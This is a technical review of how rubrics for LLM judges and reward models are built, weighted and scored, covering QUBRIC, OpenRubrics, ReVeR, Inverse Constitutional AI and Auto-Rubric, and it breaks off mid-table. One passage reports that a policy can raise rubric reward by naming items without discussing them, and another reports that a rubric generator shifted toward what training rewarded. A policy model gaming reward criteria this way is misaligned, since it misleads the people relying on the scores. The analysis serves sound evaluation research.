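OpenRubrics bans topic-specific content from its criteria. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, require it. They compare a response from a strong teacher model with one from the policy, and assume that the teacher's is better instead of using a rater's label. Their criteria cover explicit constraints in the prompt, content that only the stronger response has, content that both share, and the correct version of whatever the weaker response got wrong. Each criterion has to contain every detail needed to grade it. If A were the teacher's response and B the policy's, the rubric might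 be:

1. The response explains that water expands as it freezes.
2. The response explains that pressure builds in the water trapped between the ice and the closed tap.
3. The response recommends leaving the taps dripping.
4. The response recommends opening the cupboard doors under the sink.
5. The response is under 80 words.

The advantage is that the judge doesn't have to know the answer. Zhang and colleagues call a criterion constitutive if the judge can apply it from the criterion and the response alone, and presupposing if it depends on the judge's own knowledge. In their example, also about freezing water, "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" is constitutive and "provides a scientifically accurate explanation" is presupposing. A judge that shared B's misconception would pass B on accuracy under the OpenRubrics rubric, but not under this one. The guidelines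 in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) likewise reject "Mentions the capital city of Canada" as a criterion but accept it once it includes the name Ottawa.

Judges seem to agree more on constitutive criteria. Zhang and colleagues compared four judge models with a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The average kappa was 0.72 for constitutive criteria and 0.61 for presupposing ones, and it was higher on constitutive criteria for all four models. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison included only 59 judgments on presupposing criteria, against 5,327 on constitutive ones. Agreement between judges also doesn't guarantee that they are right.

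QUBRIC provides better evidence that the contrast itself is useful. Before training with rubrics, the policy scored 71.0 on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard. Rubrics generated from both responses raised its score to 76.5, while rubrics generated from the teacher's response alone raised it only to 71.1. On IFEval and a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, the two trained policies scored about the same.

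The main drawback of specific criteria is that they can rule out good answers that differ from the preferred one. For example, a response to the pipe prompt that advises the user to shut off the water and drain the pipes gives sound advice but fails criteria 3 and 4. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their own data. For a request to build a form for editing user profiles, the rubric required a particular list of data fields and a method called `getErrorMessage()`, which were details of the teacher's program that the user had not mentioned.

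They solve this by rewriting the prompt. They collect key points from several teacher models' responses, select one or two, and turn the prompt into a scenario in which those points are the only correct core answer. For example, "Explain how can I do machine learning trading" became a question about a trading model that does well on historical data but loses money in live trading. The correct diagnosis is that information from the future leaked into the training data.

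Making a prompt narrower wasn't enough on its own. Without key points, the rewriting model turned a question about safe testosterone levels into one about a figure in a particular 2018 guideline. All four sampled responses failed all six of the resulting criteria, which gives a policy nothing to learn from. With key points, 10 of 13 criteria separated the responses. Rewriting prompts is a reasonable option for building a training set from scratch, but it doesn't help explain existing labels, because the raters judged answers to the original prompts.

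Specific criteria also pass on mistakes. If the chosen response contains a false statement and the model copies it into the rubric, every correct response will fail that criterion. This is a serious risk for the medical pairs in OpenRubrics, where reward models selected the chosen response. A general criterion such as "Gives a factually accurate explanation" remains sound even when the chosen response is wrong.

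A policy in training can exploit specific criteria as well. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the rubric reward by 7.3 points, whereas naming only the topic lowered it by 0.4. The paper attributes the problem to the way developers add up the criteria. When the same criteria were grouped and every criterion in a group had to be met, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

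General criteria avoid these problems but often contain little information. The OpenRubrics rubrics for the character description and the carbon capture question have very similar principles, although one prompt is creative writing and the other is financial analysis. Both rubrics favor focus or relevance and discourage unnecessary length. The trained generator received only the prompts, so the lists show what it had learned from thousands of contrastive rubrics, yet someone could have written much the same principles without looking at any response pairs.

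Criteria can also be specific to the prompt without giving away the answer, so that the judge knows what to check but still has to check it. RIGHTDIFF requires such criteria. In an example from its instructions, three workers share a job and the user needs to know how long the last one takes. The instructions rule out a criterion that spells out the formula, but allow one that has the response calculate the time from the remaining work rather than the whole job.

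CDRRM has a similar rule against answer-specific details, but its published rubrics don't always follow it. One rubric for a geometry problem required the final value $1 + \sqrt{2}$. That value is correct and makes the judge's task trivial, but if the generator had made an algebra error, the judge would have rejected the right answer.

For the pipe prompt, the options compare as follows:

| Criterion | What the judge has to know | Good answers that would fail |
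|---|---|---|
| Gives a factually accurate explanation | The relevant physics | None |
| Describes correctly how freezing changes the volume of water | That water expands | Very few |
| States that water expands as it freezes | Nothing | Very few |
| Recommends at least one step for the same night | Which steps are feasible | None |
| Recommends leaving the taps dripping | Nothing | Any that rely on another sound method |

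Naming the content works well for the physics, where only one answer is right, and badly for the advice, where several are. A sensible rule is to include content in a criterion only if someone has verified it and the prompt leaves no alternative, and otherwise to describe the requirement. *Rubricon* (2026), which has similar aims, instructs the model to write a list that can evaluate any possible response, with criteria that a judge can check without specialised knowledge. It also tells the model to anticipate flaws and write criteria against them, typically beginning "Does not". Anticipating flaws is useful because a single pair contains only the flaws of two responses.

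A general principle also needs more evidence than a single pair can provide. One rater's choice between two answers about pipes doesn't establish that connected prose is better than bullet points in every domain, yet the abstraction step in OpenRubrics can produce that claim. A prompt in *SibylSense* (2026) gives the model several pairs at once and has it look for what the chosen responses consistently do and the rejected ones don't before it abstracts. The model may include a generic criterion only if the pairs show that it matters.

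## Separating hard rules from principles

In the burst-pipe example, response B's claim that water shrinks as it freezes led to a principle under the OpenRubrics instructions and a hard rule under the CDRRM instructions. The mistake is equally serious in both cases, but the two teams mean different things by "hard". The word can refer to at least three properties of a requirement. A requirement is stated if the user wrote it in the prompt, binding if breaking it makes a response unacceptable, and checkable if a program can determine from a response's text whether the response meets it.

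### Stated, binding and checkable requirements

None of these properties implies another, so all eight combinations occur:

| Stated | Binding | Checkable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A college recommendation must contain the letter p at least 15 times |
| Yes | Yes | No | A screenplay must feature a real NFL quarterback |
| Yes | No | Yes | "Ideally under 200 words" |
| Yes | No | No | "Maybe" dispel some common myths about Teslas |
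| No | Yes | Yes | A savings estimate must get its arithmetic right |
| No | Yes | No | An explanation of blockchain for the user's grandparents must avoid jargon |
| No | No | Yes | An executive summary has no headings or bullet points |
| No | No | No | A character description keeps a consistent tone |

The "binding" column is the most open to dispute. The user who asked for 15 p's set a clear condition but might well accept a response with 14.

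The blockchain example comes from RubricBench, where Zhang and colleagues had experts write down both stated and implied requirements. Another of their examples is a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes. Users leave such requirements out because they seem obvious, so a prompt that doesn't mention a requirement is weak evidence that it's optional.

A requirement stated in the prompt isn't always a hard rule, either. One RubricBench prompt is a request for Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases". The experts considered this unrealistic, so their rubric rewards a response that says so and supports a clearly defined subset of cases. A model-written rubric treated "all the cases" as mandatory and added requirements for particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned. It favoured a response that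 falsely claimed to cover everything.

In OpenRubrics, a hard rule is simply a stated requirement. CDRRM combines all three properties. It describes hard rules to the model that writes the rubric as objectively verifiable and mandatory, and to the judge as explicit requirements from the instruction.

Liu and Wang, who both worked on OpenRubrics, describe a newer system called ReVeR in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026). ReVeR writes its rubric from the prompt alone and scores each response separately. They define a hard rule as an explicit, non-negotiable requirement whose violation makes a response unacceptable. Checkability isn't part of the definition, and the judge decides how to check each rule. Under their instructions, importance alone doesn't make a criterion hard. Words such as "must", "only" and "exactly" can create a hard rule, but "maybe" and "consider" cannot.

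They then make an exception for factual correctness, which counts as a hard rule if a falsehood would make the whole response worthless. For instance, a software library that a response recommends has to exist, whether or not the user said so. The exception is sensible, but it means a hard rule no longer has to be explicit. An implied requirement about style, such as avoiding jargon for the grandparents, still counts as a principle.

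The CDRRM rule against headings in an executive summary shows the problem with treating a rule as hard just because a program can check it. Headings are easy to detect, but the rule has neither of the other two properties. The judge didn't need it for this pair, because the rejected response also violated the rule that required a complete summary.

In a second, stranger CDRRM example, a user asked whether JavaScript is a back-end or a front-end language, and the rubric made a clear conclusion about its dual nature a hard rule. The rejected response ends with a paragraph that begins "In summary" and says JavaScript excels in both roles, though the paragraph is cut off. The chosen response has no separate conclusion. The judge still failed the rejected response on this rule and passed the chosen one. An invented hard rule can thus give the judge an extra reason for a verdict it would have reached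 anyway.

Such rules can also arise without comparing responses. For the college prompt, the experts' rubric in RubricBench requires a continuous paragraph without bullet points or lists. The prompt doesn't require this, and the experts wrote their criteria without seeing any responses.

### Rigidity and necessity

Zhang and colleagues measured how often people and models write rules like these. They had Claude 4.5 Haiku give each criterion two scores from 1 to 5. Rigidity measures how tightly a criterion restricts the form or content of a response. A 5 is an inflexible rule, such as a word count, and a 1 is too vague to enforce. Necessity measures how essential the criterion is to the user's intent. A 5 means that the user requested it or that every correct answer needs it, and a 1 means that the rubric writer made it up.

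| | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria scored | 574 | 732 |
| Average rigidity | 3.26 | 3.39 |
| Average necessity | 3.83 | 3.68 |
| Necessity of 1 | 10.1% | 17.9% |
| Rigidity of 5 | 7.7% | 12.8% |
| High rigidity, low necessity | 8.4% | 13.7% |
| Correlation of rigidity and necessity | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The averages are close, but the extremes differ. Models write more strict but unnecessary rules, such as the ban on headings. However, this comparison depends on a single model's scores. By those scores, experts invented a tenth of their criteria, even after a senior reviewer had removed the subjective and non-essential ones. Some of these invented criteria, like the ban on lists, are probably real overreach, and others may be scoring errors.

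How strictly a criterion is worded is a poor guide to how much it matters, even among the human-written criteria. Their correlation between rigidity and necessity is 0.31, so rigidity accounts for about 9% of the variation in necessity. For the models' criteria, the share is under 2%.

### Whether a pair can reveal a constraint

A preference pair can suggest that a rule matters, but whether it can show that the rule is non-negotiable depends on how else the two responses differ.

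Suppose that one response breaks a rule and the other follows it. Let $\lambda$ be the number of points that the violation costs on the rater's internal scale, and let $d$ be the violating response's lead in every other respect. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that the rater picks the compliant response is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda - d)}}$$

A strong preference might correspond to a $\lambda$ of 3 and a nearly absolute rule to a $\lambda$ of 10:

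| Lead of the violating response ($d$) | Compliant response wins, $\lambda = 3$ | Compliant response wins, $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (it is worse) | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| 0 | 95.3% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 73.1% | Almost 100% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 98.2% |

A strong preference and an absolute rule produce practically the same labels when the response that violates the rule is also worse in other ways. The labels differ only when the violating response is much better in other ways. Such cases are rare in best-against-worst pairs, which make up much of OpenRubrics, because the worst response tends to be worse at almost everything.

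If a response with a lead of 4 reliably loses because it breaks a rule, then $\lambda$ is greater than 4. A response that breaks the same rule but has a lead of 12 might still win. Pairs can therefore raise the lower limit on $\lambda$ but never prove that the rule is absolute. A few reliable choices in favour of a response that breaks the rule are enough to show that the rule is not absolute.

Developers can test whether a rule is hard by pairing a good response that breaks it with a poor one that follows it. For the ban on headings, they could pair a complete, accurate executive summary that has headings with a vague one written as a plain paragraph. If raters choose the summary with headings, the ban isn't a hard rule. For the 80-word limit in the pipe prompt, they could pair a 95-word answer that gives excellent advice with a compliant answer that gives only one vague tip. They should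 repeat this test with longer answers, because a rater may accept 15 extra words but not 200.

Some existing pairs come close to this design. To find difficult examples for RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs in which the rejected response was better formatted, more confident in tone, or at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one. These pairs show that substance can outweigh polish, but not whether a particular requirement can outweigh other kinds of substance.

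The other difficulty is that a label is relative. In the college case, which Liu and Wang describe in detail, the user asked for a recommendation, but both responses asked about the user's preferences instead of naming a college. One of them was still labeled "chosen". Hard rules derived from what the chosen response did, or from how the two responses differed, would omit the main requirement, which was to recommend a college.

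Bradley–Terry scores don't show which responses are acceptable, because adding 10 points to every score leaves the probability that one response is preferred to another unchanged. Developers need to ask raters separately whether they would accept each response. If raters accept many responses that break a rule, it isn't a hard rule, no matter how often compliant responses win direct comparisons.

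Evidence from outside the ratings can sometimes show whether a requirement is a hard rule or a principle. If another program has to read the output, invalid formatting makes it useless whatever a rater thinks. Programs labelled the Synthetic-IF pairs in OpenRubrics, so those pairs don't show which constraints a person would treat as hard.

### Ways to combine the verdicts

Calling a criterion hard has no effect unless it changes how the judge or the scoring formula uses it. With the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards* (1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones), a response that fails an essential criterion can still outscore one that meets it. If a rubric has one essential, one important and two optional criteria, a response that meets only the essential one scores 1.0/2.3, or 0.43, while a response that meets only the other three scores 1.3/2.3, or 0.57.

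In OpenRubrics, Liu and colleagues instruct the judge to first pick a gatekeeper criterion, the single most important objective rule in the rubric. A rule is objective if the judge can verify it without an opinion, such as a paragraph limit, a valid JSON requirement or a ban on certain content, but not "be creative". The judge then assesses both responses on every criterion and chooses a winner.

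This again mixes up how important a criterion is with how easily it can be checked. In the character description example, the paragraph limit could have been the gatekeeper, but the hard rule requiring a vivid and unique character never could. The instructions also don't specify how the gatekeeper affects the verdict. They tell the judge to find the winner "using these simple rules", but no rules follow, so a response that fails the gatekeeper will probably lose but isn't guaranteed to.

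ReVeR takes the final decision away from the judge. The judge gives each hard rule a 0 or a 1 and each principle a whole number from 0 to 100, and a formula combines them. If $h$ is the number of hard rules that the response meets and $\bar{p}$ is its average score on the principles, the total is

$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

The second part can never exceed 100/101, or about 0.99. Dividing by 100 would allow perfect principle scores to equal one hard rule.

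Suppose a rubric has two hard rules and two principles. Response X meets both hard rules but scores 20 and 30 on the principles, an average of 25, so its total is $2 + 25/101$, or 2.25. Response Y meets one hard rule and scores 100 on both principles, so its total is $1 + 100/101$, or 1.99. The table also shows two other methods. The weighted share gives hard rules a weight of 1.0 and principles a weight of 0.7, with partial credit for principles. The veto gives 0 to any response that fails a hard rule, and gives every other response its average principle score divided by 100.

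| | Weighted share | ReVeR | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 0.69 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Response Y | 0.71 | 1.99 | 0 |

Under ReVeR, principles can only separate responses that meet the same number of hard rules. Breaking a hard rule doesn't disqualify a response, because the formula just gives one point for each hard rule met, whether the rule concerns the whole purpose of the request or a minor detail.

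The college prompt shows the consequence. It also banned the words "DuPage" and "Dade", and ReVeR's rubric had four hard rules:

1. The response names a specific college with open enrolment and regional accreditation.
2. It avoids the two banned words.
3. It contains at least 15 p's.
4. Any factual claims about the recommended college are accurate.

The chosen response failed the first rule and still scored 3.10. It got a point for the accuracy of its claims about the college it recommended, although it didn't recommend one. A response that accurately recommended a suitable college but had only 12 p's and mentioned Dade would meet two hard rules, so it couldn't score above 2.99. It would lose to the chosen response, which didn't answer the question.

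Treating implied requirements as principles causes a related problem. Suppose a user asks for exactly three paragraphs explaining blockchain to their grandparents. The paragraph count becomes a hard rule, and plain language becomes a principle. If those are the only criteria, three paragraphs full of jargon with a principle score of 10 get 1.10, which is higher than the 0.94 for four clear paragraphs with a principle score of 95.

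A veto would prevent some of these results, but it can't distinguish between responses when all of them fail. Both college responses would score 0, although one followed more of the instructions. GRPO trains a policy on score differences within a group of responses, so a group of zeros provides no training signal. A workable compromise is to apply the veto only to the few requirements that raters have shown to be binding, count how many of the other hard rules each response follows, and use that count when every response fails the veto.

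### Checking rules with a program

Language models are unreliable at counting, so ReVeR's judge can write and run short Python programs. Liu and Wang call a criterion mechanical if a program can compute the answer from the text of the response, as with word counts, forbidden terms, capitalisation, valid formatting and arithmetic. They let the judge run up to three programs per response and instruct it to put all the checks into one where possible. The judge assesses relevance, clarity and other matters of meaning by reading.

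The college prompt again shows the difference. ReVeR's program counted 16 p's in the response that the experts preferred and 13 in the other, so the first won by 3.10 to 2.00, with the same result in all six runs. Liu and Wang gave the same pair to Rubric-ARM, a related system whose judge also uses a gatekeeper but compares two responses by reading them. Its rubric contained the same rule, but the judge chose the wrong response in all three repeats, in both orders of presentation. In one order, it judged that only the 13-p response met the requirement. In the other, it judged that both had failed and preferred the 13-p response for getting "closer to 15 p's".

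Rubric-ARM's mistake in the second order was partly a counting error and partly a failure to treat the rule as hard. A response either meets a hard rule or fails it, so being "closer" should not count. Using a program to count prevents the first problem, and ReVeR's formula prevents the second by giving no credit for a near miss.

A program can still apply the wrong rule precisely. The user asked for the letter p, but ReVeR's criterion specified the lowercase letter. That made no difference here, because the preferred response has no capital P, but a response with 14 lowercase p's and two capitals would satisfy the user and fail the criterion. Programs can also fail to run properly. In the judging examples that Liu and Wang collected from a stronger model to train ReVeR, 29.1% of programs hit an error or ran out of time. That model had only one attempt per response, so Liu and Wang gave the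 finished judge three.

Arithmetic is also mechanical, but correct arithmetic may not be the most important requirement. One RubricBench user asked only what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year". The preferred response asked for the missing interest rate. The other assumed 3% and calculated $336,960.71 instead of the correct $291,271.50. ReVeR's rubric allowed stated assumptions, so ReVeR rejected this response for the wrong result. Under the experts' rubric, giving any figure without the interest rate was a fault. If the arithmetic had been correct, the two responses would have tied on ReVeR's hard rules, and the choice between them would have depended on the principles.

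### How accurately each type decides

Across the benchmarks that Liu and Wang used, 41–42% of pairs tied on hard rules. Among these pairs, the average principle score favoured the preferred response 58–59% of the time, only a little better than guessing.

The gap between the two types was wider on RubricBench's instruction-following prompts:

| What decided the pair | Share of pairs | Preference accuracy |
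|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | 60.4% | 75.8% |
| Principles | 35.0% | 43.4% |
| Nothing (equal scores) | 4.1% | Counts as an error |

Principles decided only about 43 of the 123 prompts, so their true accuracy could easily be above chance (50%), even though the measured accuracy was 43.4%. On chat prompts, a version of ReVeR with additional training was right 58.5% of the time when hard rules decided and 49.5% when principles did.

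These figures don't prove that principles are useless. Principles only matter when the hard rules fail to separate the responses, so they are probably left with the harder pairs. RubricBench also favours pairs in which the worse response looks better, and this affects a judge's impression of quality more than it affects a word count. The principle scores do contain some information, since across all the benchmarks 47% of those for preferred responses were 80 or higher, against 28% for rejected ones. But with that much overlap, a small difference between two principle averages means little, and ReVeR's formula lets any difference decide which response wins.

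The balance between hard rules and principles can also shift for reasons unrelated to what users want. The additional training rewarded ReVeR's generator when its rubric led the judge to pick the labelled response, but not when it produced a tie. Principles are scored from 0 to 100 and rarely produce ties, so the generator learned to write more of them. On the instruction-following prompts, hard rules fell from 66.1% of criteria to 52.5%, and ties fell from 4.1% of pairs to 1.4%. The prompts were the same before and after training, so a requirement's type partly reflected what the training rewarded.

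### Judges that trade away a requirement

A judge may not follow a rubric even when the rubric is correct. Zhang and colleagues gave judges the experts' own rubrics and still found cases where the judges ignored essential items. They give one example of each of four kinds of failure but don't report how common each kind is.

In the clearest case, a user needed code for spacing out planets, and the rubric required a complete replacement for one function. Response A provided it, while Response B had only a partial patch and a separate alternative. The judge correctly noted that B failed the requirement, but treated this as one consideration among several and chose B for its better diagnosis and explanation.

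In another case, the rubric for a screenplay required a real NFL quarterback and screenplay format. Response A used screenplay format, but its quarterback was fictional. Response B named a real quarterback, but set the story in college football and didn't use screenplay format. The judge found that both failed the NFL requirement, and chose A because it met four of the five criteria. Zhang and colleagues class this as a failure because the judge counted criteria instead of following the experts' priorities.

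In the remaining two cases, the rubric gave the judge no clear way to decide. When two answers about drinking water met every item, the judge made up another criterion, healthy hydration practices, to break the tie. For the SQL converter, the judge chose a response that compiled even though its conversion logic consisted only of comments. It had called compilability "central", and so put a checkable requirement ahead of the program's purpose.

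Zhang and colleagues suggest marking constraints as hard or soft, or giving them explicit weights. Labels alone might not have helped with the planet code, since the judge had already found that B failed. A formula like ReVeR's would have helped if the two responses were otherwise tied on hard rules, because the judge could not have overruled its own finding. The hydration judge would also have had principles for breaking the tie. But if all five screenplay criteria were hard rules, ReVeR's formula would have chosen response A for the same reason the judge did.

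## Finding criteria that hold across a whole dataset

Most of the methods described so far generate a new rubric for each prompt or pair. When one short list of criteria applies to thousands of prompts, developers can read ten lines instead of 40,000 comparisons to find out what a dataset rewards, and may discover a bias that nobody intended. They can also give a judge the same list for every prompt, which takes less compute than generating a rubric each time.

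A list of criteria for a whole dataset consists almost entirely of principles, because hard rules such as "stay under 80 words" come from individual prompts. At most, the list can include an instruction for the judge to enforce whatever each prompt requires.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

The idea goes back to June 2024, when Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, described it as a form of compression. In Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model judges responses by it. The inverse problem starts from the judgments and looks for the principles:

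$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original labels, $p_M(c)$ for the choices that model $M$ makes when it follows constitution $c$, and $n$ for the maximum number of principles. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match, so it is the same as preference accuracy. The algorithm has five steps:

1. **Generate.** A model sees a labelled pair and suggests short rules that might explain the choice, each beginning "Select the response that". It does this twice. One of the two prompts tells it that the annotator was looking for bad responses, which produces rules about undesirable traits.
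2. **Cluster.** An embedding model converts each rule into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm groups similar vectors.
3. **Deduplicate.** One randomly chosen rule from each cluster stays.
4. **Test.** For every pair, a model decides which response each rule favours, or that the rule doesn't apply.
5. **Filter.** Rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs are out. The rest are ranked by correct minus incorrect choices, and the top $n$, usually five, become the constitution.

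This ranking favors broad, weak rules. Out of 1,000 pairs, a rule that applies to 900 and is right 55% of the time scores 495 − 405 = 90. A rule that applies to 160 and is right 75% of the time scores 120 − 40 = 80.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on invented preferences and on AlpacaEval pairs each labelled by four people. The invented preferences included arbitrary tastes (such as cats over dogs), common preferences (such as truthful over false answers) and the same preferences with the labels reversed.

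| Data | Judge | Agreement without principles | Agreement with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Common preferences | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 92.2% |
| Common preferences, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |

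On the ordinary AlpacaEval labels, the constitution made GPT-4o slightly worse at predicting the raters' choices. The model already shared most of their preferences, and a few short rules are cruder than its own judgment. The reversed labels show more clearly that a constitution carries information, since GPT-4o would not have chosen those responses by default. But flipping GPT-4o's default choices matches 72.3% of the reversed labels, so a constitution could do well by conveying little more than an instruction to pick the worse response. The results on arbitrary tastes are better evidence, although the team derived and tested those principles on the same 30 pairs.

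When the team skipped testing the rules against the labels (steps 4 and 5) and picked rules at random instead, agreement on the reversed AlpacaEval data fell from 66.4% to 40.8%.

A later version of the algorithm, in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025), reproduced labels better in every setting tested. However, putting the extracted principles in a model's prompt did not clearly improve its answers on AlpacaEval.

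### What the principles revealed about raters

To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 rules from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. These came from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena (a website where the public compares models) and PRISM (a dataset in which people from many countries discuss values and controversial topics with models). The table paraphrases five of the rules and shows how often each picked the chosen response, with the share of pairs it applied to in brackets.

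| Select the response that... | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is too long and not concise | 52.2% (80.4%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
| repeats itself | 44.7% (7.3%) | 39.7% (12.8%) | 35.1% (3.0%) |
| uses numbered lists | 73.4% (12.2%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| takes a firm, unqualified position | 58.6% (10.8%) | 57.1% (11.4%) | 49.1% (31.2%) |
| puts staying neutral ahead of being informative | 50.0% (2.2%) | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |

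Raters favored responses with numbered lists in all three datasets. They favored more neutral responses in PRISM but less neutral ones in Chatbot Arena, so a single set of criteria for both would misrepresent at least one group of raters.

The original wording of the first rule, "overly lengthy and lacks brevity", is misleading. It applied to 97% of Chatbot Arena pairs, but that many pairs can hardly contain an overly long response, so the model probably chose whichever response was longer. Raters usually rejected responses that the model marked as redundant. They seem to have liked longer answers but disliked padding, which is a much less worrying preference than the rule suggests.

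Findeis and colleagues stress that a rule can match the labels without having influenced the rater. Very different constitutions may also fit a dataset equally well, just as several rules fitted the Alaska label. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. A biased rule that fits the data is still a useful warning, because a reward model could learn the same pattern. The data may still be biased even if the constitution contains no biased rules.

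### One list, different verdicts

As with hard rules and principles, a judge using the same list of criteria can pick different winners depending on how it combines the verdicts. A constitution usually doesn't specify how to combine them, so the judge decides.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this matters, using six models and the same three sources of preference data. In one procedure, a model saw the whole list of principles and chose a response. In the other, it applied each principle separately and the majority vote decided. The two procedures picked the same response only 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The overall choice matched the original label in 64.5% of cases, and the majority vote matched it in 60.7%.

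The wording of a single principle could also be read in different ways. When two different models both marked a principle as relevant, their choices of which response it favoured matched 72.2% of the time. When one model repeated the task, its choices matched 80.5% of the time, so much of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency and the rest came from different readings of the text.

Clearer principles helped somewhat. For ICAI+, Clifford and colleagues tested each candidate principle on up to 100 pairs, dropped the weak ones, and had a model rewrite borderline ones after seeing where they had succeeded and failed. Agreement between majority voting and the model's overall choice rose to 78.4%, and the two matched 64.6% and 65.5% of the labels, respectively. This suggests that the model had been filling gaps in the original lists with its own preferences, so some of the accuracy that developers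 attribute to a constitution may come from the judge model.

### Auto-Rubric and the coding rate

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) introduced Auto-Rubric, which checks criteria against the preference labels at an earlier stage. A model writes criteria for one pair of responses, and a judge uses them to pick between the two. If the judge picks the rejected response, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times. On HelpSteer3, these revisions raised the share of pairs for which the judge picked the preferred response from 86.1% to 95.8%. The share was higher on UltraFeedback, where it rose from 93.9% to 99.2%, probably because GPT-4's labels are more uniform than people's.

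Thousands of criteria produced this way would overlap heavily. Auto-Rubric selects a compact set by maximising the coding rate:

$$C(R) = \frac{1}{2} \log \det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\, E_R^{\top} E_R\right)$$

$R$ is the set of criteria and $|R|$ is its size. The columns of $E_R$ are the criteria's embeddings, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the team set to 0.5. The determinant behaves like a volume that is larger when the embeddings point in different directions than when they are nearly parallel. The coding rate therefore measures how varied the criteria are in meaning.

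Suppose the set contains only "States facts correctly", and each embedding has length 1. The coding rate is $\frac{1}{2}\log(1 + 4)$, or 0.805 with natural logarithms. With a second criterion whose similarity to the first is $s$ (1 for identical meaning, 0 for unrelated), the formula becomes $\frac{1}{2}\log(9 - 4s^2)$. The similarities below are invented:

| Second criterion | Similarity to the first | Coding rate | Gain |
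|---|---|---|---|
| Contains no factual errors | 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.071 |
| Gives steps the user can take tonight | 0.2 | 1.090 | 0.285 |

Auto-Rubric would add the criterion about steps, because its gain is four times as large. Adding a copy of the first criterion to these two criteria would lower the coding rate by 0.025, because the formula divides by the number of criteria. The algorithm adds whichever criterion brings the largest gain and works through the data in batches of ten pairs. It stops after two batches in a row bring almost no gain.

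On HelpSteer3 this happened after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria selected. A model then organised them under five headings, each with several specific checks: factual accuracy, compliance with the prompt's requirements, clarity, complete coverage, and fidelity to the narrative and context.

The coding rate does not depend on the preference labels. Inverse Constitutional AI tests every surviving rule across the dataset, whereas Auto-Rubric requires a criterion to explain only the pair it came from. Selecting by coding rate could even favour a strange criterion from a mislabelled pair, because it resembles nothing else in the set. Still, this method beat random selection by 3.2 points on RewardBench 2 and 1.3 on RM-Bench.

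Xie and colleagues compared several judges with and without a fixed list. The figures are average accuracies on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with objectively correct answers:

| List given to the judge | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.84% | 82.95% | 82.47% | 87.04% | 86.33% |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 84.45% | 85.55% | 83.54% | 89.15% | 87.75% |
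| Auto-Rubric, from HelpSteer3 | 84.60% | 84.57% | 86.26% | 89.30% | 88.85% |
| Auto-Rubric, from UltraFeedback | 84.42% | 85.54% | 85.09% | 89.10% | 88.04% |

A list derived from a small sample clearly helps, but its advantage over the older Inverse Constitutional AI is small and inconsistent. With Qwen3-14B, Inverse Constitutional AI scored a point higher than the HelpSteer3 rubric. Auto-Rubric's largest lead, with Qwen3-32B, comes mainly from JudgeBench, where it scored 80.86% and Inverse Constitutional AI scored 70.85%.

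The team emphasises that the Qwen3-8B judge with the HelpSteer3 rubric averages 2.6 points more than Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a conventional reward model that was trained on 26 million pairs and averages 81.98%. They describe this as a 370,000-fold reduction in data. But the same judge scored 81.84% with no rubric and no pairs, so most of its ability came from its earlier training. A Skywork model trained on more data scored 90.93%, higher than any judge in the table.

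Accuracy was stable across five complete runs on different samples of HelpSteer3, with standard deviations below 0.4 points on every benchmark. The five rubrics may still have contained different criteria. Rubrics derived from human labels and from GPT-4 labels also performed similarly, perhaps because the criteria are so general that both kinds of rater would accept them.

### Rubrics for images

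*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the approach to image generation and editing. For each of about 100 preference pairs, a vision-language model, which can read text and images, writes five candidate rubrics and revises any that lead to the wrong choice. About 87% pass at the first attempt, and fewer than 4% still fail after revision. In place of the coding-rate step, a language model merges the rubrics that pass into one rubric for each task, with headings such as overall alignment with the prompt, composition and fine detail.

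The rubric raised accuracy for every judge tested. HPDv3 and the first MM-RewardBench2 column cover images generated from text, and the other two cover edited images:

| Judge | HPDv3 | MM-RewardBench2, generation | MM-RewardBench2, editing | EditReward-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2% | 57.6% | 59.2% | 54.0% |
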